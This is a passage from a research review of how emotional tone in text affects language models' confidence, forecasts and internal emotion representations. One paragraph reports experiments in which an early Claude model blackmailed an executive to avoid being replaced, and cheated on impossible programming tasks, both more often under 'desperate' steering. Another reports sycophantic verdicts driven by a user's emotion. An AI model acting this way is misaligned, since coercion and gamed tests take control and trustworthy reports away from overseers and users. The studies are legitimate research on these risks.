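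This error can also look like mood contagion. An alarmed report is likely to focus on the latest failures, and a model that gives too little weight to the longer record will raise its forecast too far even if the alarmed tone has no effect on it.

Telling the models how reliable a source was did not solve the problem. Some prompts included a source's report of the probability of heads and gave the accuracy of the source's earlier reports as either 95% or 55%. A sensible reader would discount the report from the start and abandon it once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models Li and colleagues tested this way, only Qwen3-32B did both.

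The models did much better after writing down the total numbers of heads and tails. When three of them did this while reasoning before they answered, they treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67, whether the prompt had listed the tosses or summarised them. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64 for both formats, although Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Sol gave summaries only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave lists. The best current models can evidently count coin tosses properly, but an email that mentions "constant delays" contains nothing to count.

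### More news, higher forecasts

News is harder to weigh than coin tosses because the model has to work out what each article is evidence of and how much it adds. Lu and Zhang's small models gave higher forecasts when they had more articles to read. The 500 questions came from forecasting platforms, and the answer was yes for 15% of them. The average forecast was 20% with no articles and 46% with three to five.

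That comparison mixes different questions, and events that attract more coverage may be more likely to happen. Adding articles to the same questions is a fairer test. When Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles, the average forecast rose by 3 to 7 points, depending on the forecaster. Coverage can be weak evidence that an event is about to happen, but these forecasts were already far too high on average.

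News made the forecasts less accurate overall, even where it contained useful information. Adding article search slightly improved the AUROC of one forecaster built on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.71 to 0.72. But its average forecast rose from 33% to 49%, and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, the same as answering 50% to every question. Answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127.

Larger models had more mixed results. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 questions about events in 2025, both without news and with up to ten short news extracts. With news, the models' average accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance and from 52% to 59% on sport, but fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment and from 68% to 58% on technology. GPT-5's accuracy did not fall in any category. Each category had only 25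 questions, so the differences between categories are rough, but they show that extra reading can make a capable model's forecasts worse.

Karkar and Chopra describe several questions on which reading news changed a model's answer from right to wrong. In one, the model had to predict whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. It first answered no, on the grounds that the index was near a level it had struggled to pass and that few trading days were left. After reading about record highs and analysts' rising targets, it answered yes.

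Another question was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model answered no with a confidence of 0.85, citing precedent and political obstacles. After reading headlines from April and May suggesting that such tariffs were "likely", it answered yes with a confidence of 0.65. The headlines were some evidence that tariffs might rise, but the question was whether tariffs above 150% would take effect by the deadline, and none did.

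## Does tone change a model's belief or only its words?

An alarmed report could raise a model's belief, meaning its internal confidence, that a delivery will be late. It could also affect only the number the model states, or only the language around that number. Most experiments on tone measure just one of these three effects. Stated and internal confidence often differ, so a change in the stated number doesn't by itself show that the model's belief changed.

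### Telling the possibilities apart

Suppose again that a model answers 40% after the calm supplier report and 55% after the alarmed one. Either of the first two rows of the table could explain this. In the third row, the model would answer 40% after both reports but sound more worried after the alarmed one.

| What the alarm changes | Internal probability of lateness | Stated probability | Prose |
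|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Rises from 40% to 55% | Rises from 40% to 55% | May change |
| Stated number only | Stays at 40% | Rises from 40% to 55% | May change |
| Prose only | Stays at 40% | Stays at 40% | Becomes more worried |

A model may be right to change its belief when a source sounds alarmed, since alarm can be evidence. Changing only its stated confidence is harder to defend, because the stated confidence then no longer matches the model's own estimate.

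To find out which row applies, a researcher needs three measurements after each report. The researcher can ask whether the next delivery will be late and record the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no", then ask for a percentage in a separate request. For the third measurement, people who don't know which report the model read can judge how worried its reply sounds. Counting matching answers across repeated samples works less well, because a model may answer "no" ten times out of ten both when it puts the chance of lateness at 40% and when it puts it at 48%.

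Internal and stated confidence should be measured in separate requests, because asking a model to express confidence can change the internal measure. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that the token probabilities of multiple-choice answers had an average calibration error of 0.11 when models simply answered and 0.28 when they had to phrase the answer with a hedge.

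Samanta and colleagues' study of Reddit disputes came closest to finding a change only in wording, since the poster's tone affected the models' sympathy more than their verdicts.

### How far stated and internal confidence agree

Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated measure, followed by agreement across ten samples, then hedges, and finally stated percentages. The order partly reversed when a smaller group of models answered without options to choose from. Hedges then did better than token probabilities, but both were poor, with errors of 0.49 and 0.54.

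Those results compare each measure with accuracy, whereas Kumaran and colleagues compared stated confidence with confidence based on token probabilities. Across four models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between the two was only about 0.3 to 0.4, so either would explain roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in the other.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of such disagreements inside three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained probes, simple formulas that make predictions from a model's activations. In one Qwen model, a probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly, even though nobody had asked the model for its confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations,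 with a cosine below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one.

The two signals could be related even if their directions are not, because activations vary more in some directions than in others. Miao and Ungar tested this more directly by steering, which means adding to or suppressing a model's activations while it runs. Steering along the direction for stated confidence moved Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on maths problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. The model was rating its chances without solving the problems, so this shows that stated confidence can change without a change in ability. But when a model solved problems and rated itself in the same reply, stronger steering also made its answers less accurate.

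*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a similar result by Yuan and colleagues. A probe could predict whether an answer was correct, but the model's written confidence gave almost no information about whether it was correct.

*Oops, Wait* (2026), however, reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 between stated confidence and a measure based on token probabilities in three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Two of the models had a rank correlation of 1.00, which would be very unlikely across hundreds of separate answers, so the figures probably compare a few group averages. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between individual answers.

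The effect of tone is also hard to measure in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, so an enthusiastic report has little room to raise the number.

### What a model's hedges reveal

A model that switches from "possibly late" to "probably late" after reading an alarmed report may not have changed its estimate. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use such phrases consistently, even if people would use them differently. For each phrase, they averaged a model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it. They estimated this confidence by sampling more answers and counting how many did not contradict the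 sentence.

They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions, using a model's average confidence for a phrase to predict its confidence in new sentences with that phrase. The typical error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 across models when the average came from the same set of questions, and from 0.12 to 0.29 when it came from a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but its phrases also had very similar averages, which keeps the errors small without making the phrases informative.

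Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges is therefore more informative than whether it uses "possibly" or "probably".

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. They measured how often answers with each confidence phrase were correct, and found that this accuracy was stable across similar questions but inconsistent across different ones.

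Researchers call a model's wording "faithful" when it sounds as certain as the model's internal confidence warrants. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, scored each claim in an answer as

faithfulness = 1 − |how certain the claim sounds − internal confidence|

Suppose a model states without hedging that Woody Allen directed a film, but four of its ten sampled answers contradict this. The claim sounds 100% certain but the model's internal confidence is 60%, so the score is 0.6. To get an overall score, the researchers averaged the scores within bands of internal confidence and then across the bands. A model that never hedges therefore scores about 0.5, even if it is usually sure of its answers.

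Three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 on general-knowledge questions. When the researchers asked them to express uncertainty, the scores rose only to between 0.55 and 0.59, so most of the added hedges did not match the models' internal confidence. The researchers then trained each model on its own sampled answers, rewritten with hedges that matched how often the samples agreed. This raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79 but lowered the largest model's accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions and the style of hedge.

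Faithful wording would not prevent mood contagion. If alarm had distorted the model's internal estimate, a faithful model would report the distorted estimate accurately.

### Irrelevant text and stock phrases

Irrelevant text can make a model more confident in the same reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave Qwen3-32B its own nearly finished solutions to maths problems and asked how confident it was in them. The model gave the highest rating 62% of the time when it saw only the problem and solution, and 90% of the time when about 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays came before the same problem and solution. Even 128 tokens of Shakespeare raised the figure to 68%.

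The emotion in Shakespeare's plays probably doesn't explain the increase, because an earlier exchange about a different problem also raised the figure, to 78%.

The irrelevant text changed the model's behavior as well as its rating. When the researchers removed the last 64 tokens of a solution and let the model continue, it finished within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without the plays and 46% with them. With the plays, it also wrote "wait" and "but" less often, which suggests it was checking its work less. The extra confidence was not justified, since all five models the researchers tested were less accurate on olympiad problems after reading the plays.

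The phrases in a model's own reasoning may also affect its confidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, searched the reasoning of seven models for phrases that accompanied high or low confidence. They mainly measured internal confidence, using the probability the model gave its chosen option after it finished reasoning. Surprisingly, some fragments that sound hesitant, such as "option perhaps answer", accompanied higher confidence.

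The paper's evidence that the phrases cause the confidence is weak. Telling the small model Phi-4 mini to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence cut its calibration error from 0.285 to 0.128. But telling it to use the phrases cut the error almost as much, to 0.132, while its accuracy fell from 66% to about 25%. Given that accuracy and error, its average confidence was at most 38%. So confidence fell, although it should have risen if the phrases cause it. The instructions probably disrupted the model's reasoning in other ways.

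A model may have learned some of its habits of stating confidence from training texts that mention confidence but are unrelated to the question. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) introduced TracVC, a method to look for such influences. For each question, TracVC finds ten training texts that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. It then estimates how strongly each text influenced the stated confidence by comparing how training on that text and training on the model's reply would each adjust the model.

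The researchers compared every text in one group with every text in the other. The texts related to the question had more influence in 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B and 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B. These are rough estimates, since the researchers did not retrain the models without the texts to see whether the stated confidence changed. If they are right, OLMo2-13B has partly learned what statements of confidence usually look like, rather than when confidence is justified. A model like that could also learn to give higher numbers after alarmed text because the two often appear together.

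### Confidence affects what a model does

Despite these problems, a model's confidence can affect what it does. Kumaran and colleagues let models decline to answer difficult factual questions, then steered one model, Gemma 3 27B, towards higher or lower confidence. It declined 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Steering worked mostly by shifting the model's internal confidence between declining and the possible answers, rather than by changing how much confidence it needed to answer.

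The steering experiment concerns internal confidence, while the evidence about stated confidence is only correlational. In all four models, the confidence a model stated before it had the option to decline helped predict whether it would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities and the difficulty of the question. Stated confidence helped predict this even though it was worse than token probabilities at identifying correct answers.

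Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced where Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence comes from. The model appears to assess its answer at the line break right after it, then retrieve that assessment when asked for a rating. For questions the model answered with high confidence, replacing the activations at that line break with ones from a low-confidence question lowered its stated confidence, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Activations from another high-confidence question had much less effect.

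The stored assessment also contained information that token probabilities did not. So if a report's alarmed tone changes the model's stated confidence but not its token probabilities, the tone may still have changed the assessment from which the model derives its stated confidence. A researcher would have to examine the activations as well to rule this out.

A model's actions can also help show whether tone has changed its belief. Suppose the purchasing manager lets the model decide whether to place a backup order. If an alarmed tone raises the model's stated chance of lateness but never affects its orders, the tone may have changed little besides that number. If the model orders more often, its belief may have changed, or it may have become more cautious without thinking lateness any more likely.

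### Calm prose can hide a changed number

Models often reply calmly to emotional text, so a calm reply doesn't show that the text's tone left the model's probability unchanged. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) had four models reply to or continue about 23,000 social media posts on climate change. A separate program classified the emotion in each text. The models tended to produce neutral text from angry, fearful and sad posts, especially in replies, and most of their output was less emotionally intense than the originals. Gemma was a partial exception. More than half of its replies to emotional Reddit comments were neutral, but 21% of its replies to comments expressing disgust were angry.

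These models are now old, and the researchers did not ask them for probabilities. But a model that behaves the same way could read the alarmed supplier report, reply that "some delays are possible", and still raise its forecast from 40% to 55%. Zhang and colleagues' study of gain and loss wording found a similar mismatch between confidence ratings and explanations.

The emotional language of a reply can also change for good reasons. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) told four small models to imagine that they could feel emotions and to choose words describing their reactions to 1,000 false headlines. Without a label, most of the words were negative. When the prompt labeled the headlines false without changing their wording, three of the four models chose mostly positive words. Learning that an alarming story is false is a good reason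 to sound less alarmed. Claude Haiku 4.5 described itself as "confident" 22% of the time without the label and 99.6% of the time with it. The alternatives were "neutral" and "confused", so "confident" described a simulated feeling rather than a probability.

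## Does a language model have anything like a mood?

A mood, as the term is used here, is an internal state that earlier text produces in a model and that shifts its later judgements about something else. This definition leaves open whether the model feels anything. Researchers can make a language model more cautious by shifting its activations in a direction associated with fear, even on tasks unrelated to the scenes from which they learned that direction. There is much less evidence that ordinary gloomy text produces a similar state and that this state then affects unrelated judgements.

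Suppose the purchasing manager pastes in a newspaper story about a fatal fire, asks for a summary, and then asks how likely a supplier's next delivery is to be late. If the story raises the forecast from 43% to 48%, the model has behaved like Johnson and Tversky's readers. To attribute the increase to a mood, a researcher would also have to show that the story produced an internal state, that this state lasted until the question about the supplier, and that it caused the increase. Most studies test only one or two of these steps.

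### Emotion vectors in Claude

The most detailed search for such states is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "calm". Each story had to show a character feeling the emotion but could not name it. They then averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in unemotional dialogues. They call the resulting directions "emotion vectors".

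These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for more. When the dose changes from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector becomes more active, although the user sounds equally cheerful in both versions. So the vector can track how dangerous a situation is even when the writer's tone doesn't suggest danger.

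Adding these vectors changes the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, enough that an activity otherwise chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points. This resembles integral affect more than mood, because the researchers attached the emotion to the activity the model was judging.

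Other experiments applied a vector throughout a task. In one scenario, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 learned that a company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model used blackmail 22% of the time without steering, 72% of the time with the "desperate" vector added, and never with the same amount of "calm". Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is positive or negative. In a set of impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. In one example from Sofroniew and colleagues, the steered model cheats without any sign of desperation in its text.

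Those are large effects on behaviour, but the researchers held the emotion in place artificially. They also looked for an emotional state that lasted by itself and didn't find one. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a character's emotion while the character talked about something neutral. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% of such cases, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples.

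A model may not need a lasting state to behave as if it had one, because it can look back at the earlier text and recreate the relevant emotion each time it produces a token. Sofroniew and colleagues saw something like this when a user described a marriage as going either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. Activity in the network's later layers still differed between the two versions while the model read about the party, and the "happy" vector was more active in the "good" version just before the reply. This shows that emotional context carries forward, but trouble in a marriage is relevant to advice about an anniversary party, so a test for mood would need an unrelated second topic.

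Training can also give a model a lasting tendency toward certain emotional tones that no particular text causes. The "gloomy" and "brooding" vectors were more active just before a reply in the finished Sonnet 4.5 than in the version before assistant training, and the "enthusiastic" and "playful" vectors were less active. Cho and Koshiyama found that two later Claude models made slightly pessimistic forecasts, which may or may not be connected.

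### Fear in the prompt and fear in the activations

A simpler way to give a model an emotion is to describe one in the prompt. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) compared this with steering, mainly in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. One task offered a choice between a certain sum and a gamble, for example $5 for sure or a 10% chance of $100. This gamble is worth $10 on average, so a model that maximises its expected winnings should take it. Without any emotion, Qwen followed this rule almost exactly, switching sharply from the certain sum to the gamble once the gamble was worth more.

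When the prompt described fear, Qwen almost never gambled, however good the odds. When it described anger, Qwen gambled even when the certain sum was worth more. When the researchers added fear to Qwen's activations, the model became gradually more cautious but still gambled more as the gamble improved, which is closer to how frightened people behave.

Tak and colleagues also estimated how much weight the model gave to each stated probability p, using a standard formula from research on human choice:

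w(p) = exp[−β × (−ln p)^α]

If α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability. If β were 3, an 80% chance would count as only 51%. With no emotion in the prompt, Qwen's weights were close to the true probabilities. With fear in the prompt, even a high probability received a low weight. The researchers inferred these weights from choices, and the prompt had already stated the odds, so a model that read the chance correctly as 80% but imitated a frightened person would produce the same curve as one that underestimated the chance.

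This kind of role-play is the most likely explanation for the prompted results. According to Tak and colleagues, when the emotion was prompted, the model reasoned in a neutral tone and used the emotion as a premise, roughly "because I feel X, I choose Y". Steering made the tone of the reasoning emotional. The results for sadness also suggest role-play. An earlier experiment found that sadness makes people less averse to gambles with unknown odds. Adding sadness to Qwen's activations made it less averse too, but describing sadness in the prompt made it slightly more averse, as one might expect from a model guessing how a sad person would act.

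Over all the tasks together, however, prompting shifted Qwen more consistently than steering did in the direction reported for people. Inducing anger by either method did not make Qwen rely more on stereotypes.

Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in their study of financial news. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This lets a researcher turn one feature up or down. In one test, the model had to choose between two equally risky projects, one worth more than the other. Even a very cautious investor should pick the more valuable project. Turning up a "risk aversion" feature never changed that choice, but increasingly strong instructions to be risk-averse eventually made the model pick the worse project. The instructions also altered many unrelated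 features, including ones to do with evaluating investments.

Adjusting a positive-sentiment feature inside Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) gradually changed how many news stories the model classified as positive. Telling the model to be "less optimistic" changed its classifications abruptly, and the resulting portfolio performed well below the original. So an internal state can change how a model classifies the same story. But positive sentiment is obviously related to whether news is positive, so this result doesn't show an effect on an unrelated judgement.

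### A fear direction and unsafe buildings

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, came closer to testing an unrelated judgement. Zhou measured the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, while it processed photographs of frightening and neutral scenes, and took the average difference as a fear direction. The photographs had been screened to remove earthquakes, rubble, war and similar subjects, so that the direction wouldn't simply detect damage. Zhou then added half of that difference to the model's activations while it assessed buildings after earthquakes.

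The model wrote a structured description of each building from photographs. It then consulted similar cases and inspection rules, and labelled the building green, yellow or red, where red means unsafe. Of the 65 buildings in the test, 37 were unsafe. Without steering, the model labelled ten of those red (27.0%). Steering it with the fear direction raised that to 28 (75.7%).

More detections could mean that the model had become better at recognising unsafe buildings, or only that it had become readier to call any building unsafe. Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception, separates the two. It uses the hit rate H, the share of unsafe buildings labelled red, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of other buildings labelled red. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

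sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the model tells unsafe buildings from the rest. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence it takes for the model to answer "unsafe". Because z is infinite at 0%, Zhou added a half to each count and one to each total. This makes the unsteered model's hit rate 10.5/38, or 27.6%, and its false-alarm rate 0.5/29, or 1.7%. The z values are −0.59 and −2.11, which give a d′ of 1.52 and a c of 1.35.

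| | Without steering | With the fear direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe buildings labelled red | 10 of 37 | 28 of 37 |
| Other buildings labelled red | 0 of 28 | 10 of 28 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.52 | 1.03 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.35 | −0.16 |

The model's criterion for calling a building unsafe fell a long way, but its sensitivity, or ability to tell unsafe buildings from safe ones, did not improve. It found 18 more unsafe buildings and wrongly condemned ten safe ones. A fearful supplier forecast would likewise catch more late deliveries and raise more false alarms.

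It is less clear whether steering made the model worse at telling buildings apart, despite the drop in d′. Zhou also lowered the cut-off on the unsteered model's probabilities until 38 buildings were red, the same number as with steering. This left the evidence unchanged, but d′ fell even further, to 0.53. The scores imply 25 hits and 13 false alarms, compared with 28 and 10 for the steered model. A difference of three buildings is too small to show which method discriminates better.

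Zhou's controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. A random direction of equal strength raised the number of detected unsafe buildings only from 10 to 12, and a happiness direction raised it to 11. Subtracting the fear direction left no red labels. But Zhou could not run the comparison with sadness, because every strength that made the model more likely to call a photograph sad made it call nearly all of them sad. The effect could therefore come from negative emotion in general. The study also covers only one model and one small test set.

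A lower criterion could mean that the model believes danger is more likely or that it is just more willing to warn of it, since either would produce more red labels. Steering the model only while it described the building produced 94% of the extra detections, and steering it only while it chose the label produced almost none, so the change began mostly during the description. The average severity of the descriptions rose both when Zhou added the fear direction and when Zhou subtracted it, but the labels moved in opposite directions, so exaggerated damage alone doesn't explain the change in labels.

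### Emotional scenes before a task

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether text alone would have an effect similar to steering, in which a researcher changes the model's internal state directly. They had a model imagine a scene that would cause happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion, and left the scene in the conversation. The model then played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws from four decks of cards 100 times. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money overall because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 a draw and make money overall. The player has to learn from experience which decks are better.

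The emotional scenes made no significant difference on average. In some combinations of model and set-up, anger made the model less sensitive to penalties and quicker to settle on a few decks, but with so many combinations, some differences could appear by chance. The models were fairly small, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, but the result still counts against a strong, lasting mood because this experiment fits the definition better than most, since the scene had nothing to do with the cards.

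Earlier work found larger effects of anxiety. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Coda-Forno and colleagues in which anxiety-inducing text made a model more biased and led it to explore more when choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. A 2025 paper by Ben-Zion and colleagues found that emotional material changed models' answers to standard psychological questionnaires. A questionnaire about anxiety is a weak test of mood, since a model that has just read a frightening story may answer as the person in the story would. The increase in exploration is harder to explain that way.

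Emotional context also shifts models' moral judgements. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that positive emotions raised seven models' ratings of how acceptable an act was by up to 1.21 points, and that negative emotions lowered them by up to 1.15. Smaller models' ratings shifted more, and human raters showed no such pattern. The exceptions were remorse, which raised acceptability, and relief, which lowered it. If the models had taken on the mood of the text, remorse should have made them harsher. They may instead have judged the person, since someone who regrets an act can seem less blameworthy than someone who is relieved to have got away with it.

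### Asking a model how it feels

*Don't Ask* (2026) suggests that if a model is asked about its mood after reading an alarmed report, its answer won't describe the state the report produced. The researchers compared eight models' numerical ratings of their own feelings with readings from their activations. The ratings were unrelated to readings taken before the question and weakly matched those taken after it. Asking the question had changed the state, and so did asking an unemotional question about the length of the previous reply. The ratings weren't arbitrary, though, because steering moved them in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and feeling.

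Models' reported feelings can follow events in a lifelike way. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. The models made 90 choices between gambles and guaranteed amounts, and were asked every two or three rounds how happy they were. All four reported more happiness after wins than after losses. In GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, earlier results affected these ratings for longer than they did in 747 people who had played a similar game. This resembles a persistent mood, but a model can also work out a plausible happiness rating from the results it has seen. The study didn't test whether a losing streak changed a model's judgement of anything outside the game.

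Reported feelings also do not reliably explain decisions. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. Most rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, put large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only halfway to the bottom. This difference largely disappeared when the models chose between gambles, and their ratings did not consistently predict their choices better than the amounts of money did.

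### Rival explanations

Role-play explains why fear in a prompt has such extreme effects, and it may explain part of the steering results too. Adding fear to a model's activations could lead it to write as a frightened character would. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that their emotion vectors help a model simulate characters. They argue that the vectors still matter, because the assistant that users talk to is also a character the model plays. A purchasing manager whose forecast rises because of role-play has the same problem as one whose model is in a bad mood. But role-play should depend heavily on whether the text contains a cue for the model to adopt an emotion, and a supplier report doesn't.

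A simpler explanation is that gloomy words make other gloomy words more likely. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much of the evidence for emotion inside models word association alone could explain. He used older word vectors, which are based on the words that usually appear near a word and stay the same in every sentence. Averaging the vectors of a story's words was enough to distinguish twelve emotions in stories written to avoid naming them, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Detecting an emotion in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model has an emotional state.

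Word association does not easily explain some of the other results. Changing one number in the Tylenol message leaves the vocabulary almost the same, yet the "terrified" vector responds. Barenholtz also does not address what happens when researchers change the activations. Association could play a part there too, because emotion vectors make related words more probable, and a fear direction might favour the label "unsafe" because the word is associated with fear. But in Zhou's experiment, steering the model while it chose the label had almost no effect, so any such association must have worked through the description the model wrote first.

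The vectors might also represent situations rather than emotions. Stories about desperate people are mostly about people with few options and little time. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's method can't tell a representation of desperation from a representation of such circumstances. On this reading, steering with "desperate" amounts to telling the model that it has few options and little time. A fear direction might similarly represent the presence of danger. A model steered with it should then label more buildings unsafe, which would be a reasonable response to false information.

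For supplier reports, the most important explanation is that the model draws conclusions about the writer. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the speaker's emotion separately from the other party's, so it can treat alarm as a fact about the manager or the report's author. It could then raise its forecast because alarmed writers often have good reason to be alarmed, or give the answer the writer seems to want.

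*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent verdicts on people who had posted about a moral dispute with the verdicts the models gave when replying to those people. Adding an emotional state to the user's message made all seven models more likely to clear someone they had independently judged to be at fault. Positive emotions had nearly as strong an effect as negative ones. This suggests a tendency to please or comfort the user, which would make verdicts kinder in both cases. If the models had taken on the user's mood, positive and negative emotions should have shifted their verdicts in opposite directions.

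## How can an experiment separate updating from mood contagion?

The obvious experiment is to give a model two reports with the same facts, one calm and one alarmed, and compare its forecasts. If the experimenter assigns the tone at random, the tone carries no information, but the model isn't told this. It may reasonably treat the alarm as evidence that the writer had some reason for it. A difference between the two forecasts could therefore come from updating, so it doesn't prove mood contagion.

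If a model assumed that the selective writer wrote every report, it would be right to answer 53% after the alarmed report and 33% after the calm one.

### What a model infers from one changed detail

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, ran into this problem when they used models to simulate shoppers. They gave GPT-4o-mini a randomly chosen price for a product and asked it to fill in other details of the scene. At higher prices, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product, and more days until the product expired. Such guesses make sense in real shops, where prices tend to move together, but they mean the experiment changed much more than one price. Unlike the people who took the same survey, the simulated shoppers bought more as the price rose from very low levels.

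*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the general problem that altering a prompt also changes a model's assumptions about details the prompt leaves out, because the model treats the altered prompt as a request to describe a plausible situation.

People also infer other facts from a single detail. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018), Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey asked 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons, which they described as either a democracy or not a democracy. In the basic version of the survey, that description changed people's beliefs about all ten background features the researchers asked about, including the country's wealth, religion and trade with the United States.

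In a study of tone, the experimenter could follow each report with background questions, such as whether the supplier has recently lost staff or received other complaints. If an alarmed tone changes the model's answers, the model is probably inferring unstated facts about the supplier, although mood contagion could also make all its guesses more pessimistic.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three ways to stop people from making such inferences. Asking them to think about the situation in the abstract did not work. Stating more background details weakened inferences about those details and closely related ones, but almost never removed them, and it did not help with other details. The best method was a story in which chance decided whether the country stayed democratic. A gunman shot the president, who either survived or died, and the death led to a military coup.

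### Six tests

Six changes to the basic experiment can help to show whether a model is updating.

| Change to the experiment | If the model is updating | If the shift is mood contagion |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about something unrelated | That forecast stays the same | That forecast may shift too |
| Say that software chose the tone at random | The effect of tone disappears | The effect remains |
| Add the facts the writer might have known | The effect shrinks towards zero | The effect stays about the same |
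| Show the writer's track record | The effect is larger if the writer's alarm has been informative | The effect is the same for every writer |
| Withdraw the report | The forecast returns to its starting point | Part of the shift remains |
| Ask for the chance of an on-time delivery | It falls by as much as the chance of lateness rose | The two changes may not match |

Asking the model an unrelated question follows Johnson and Tversky, who found that reading sad stories raised people's estimates of dangers the stories never mentioned. It is hard to justify a model changing its forecast for a football match because it read a supplier report written in an alarmed tone. But a model whose football forecast doesn't change could still overreact to the tone when judging the supplier, for example because words such as "nightmare" often appear near words such as "late".

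Reversing the question, as with inverted pairs, catches a different error. After reading alarmed text, a model might give higher numbers whatever the question, raising its estimates of both the chance of lateness and the chance of punctuality. A consistently gloomy model would still pass this test, because it would raise its estimate for lateness and lower its estimate for punctuality.

### Telling the model that the tone is random

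The most direct test is to tell the model that the tone is uninformative. The prompt could say that the buyer's email program rewrites every report in a randomly chosen style. The likelihood ratio for the tone is then 1, so if the model treats the explanation as true, tone should not affect its forecast.

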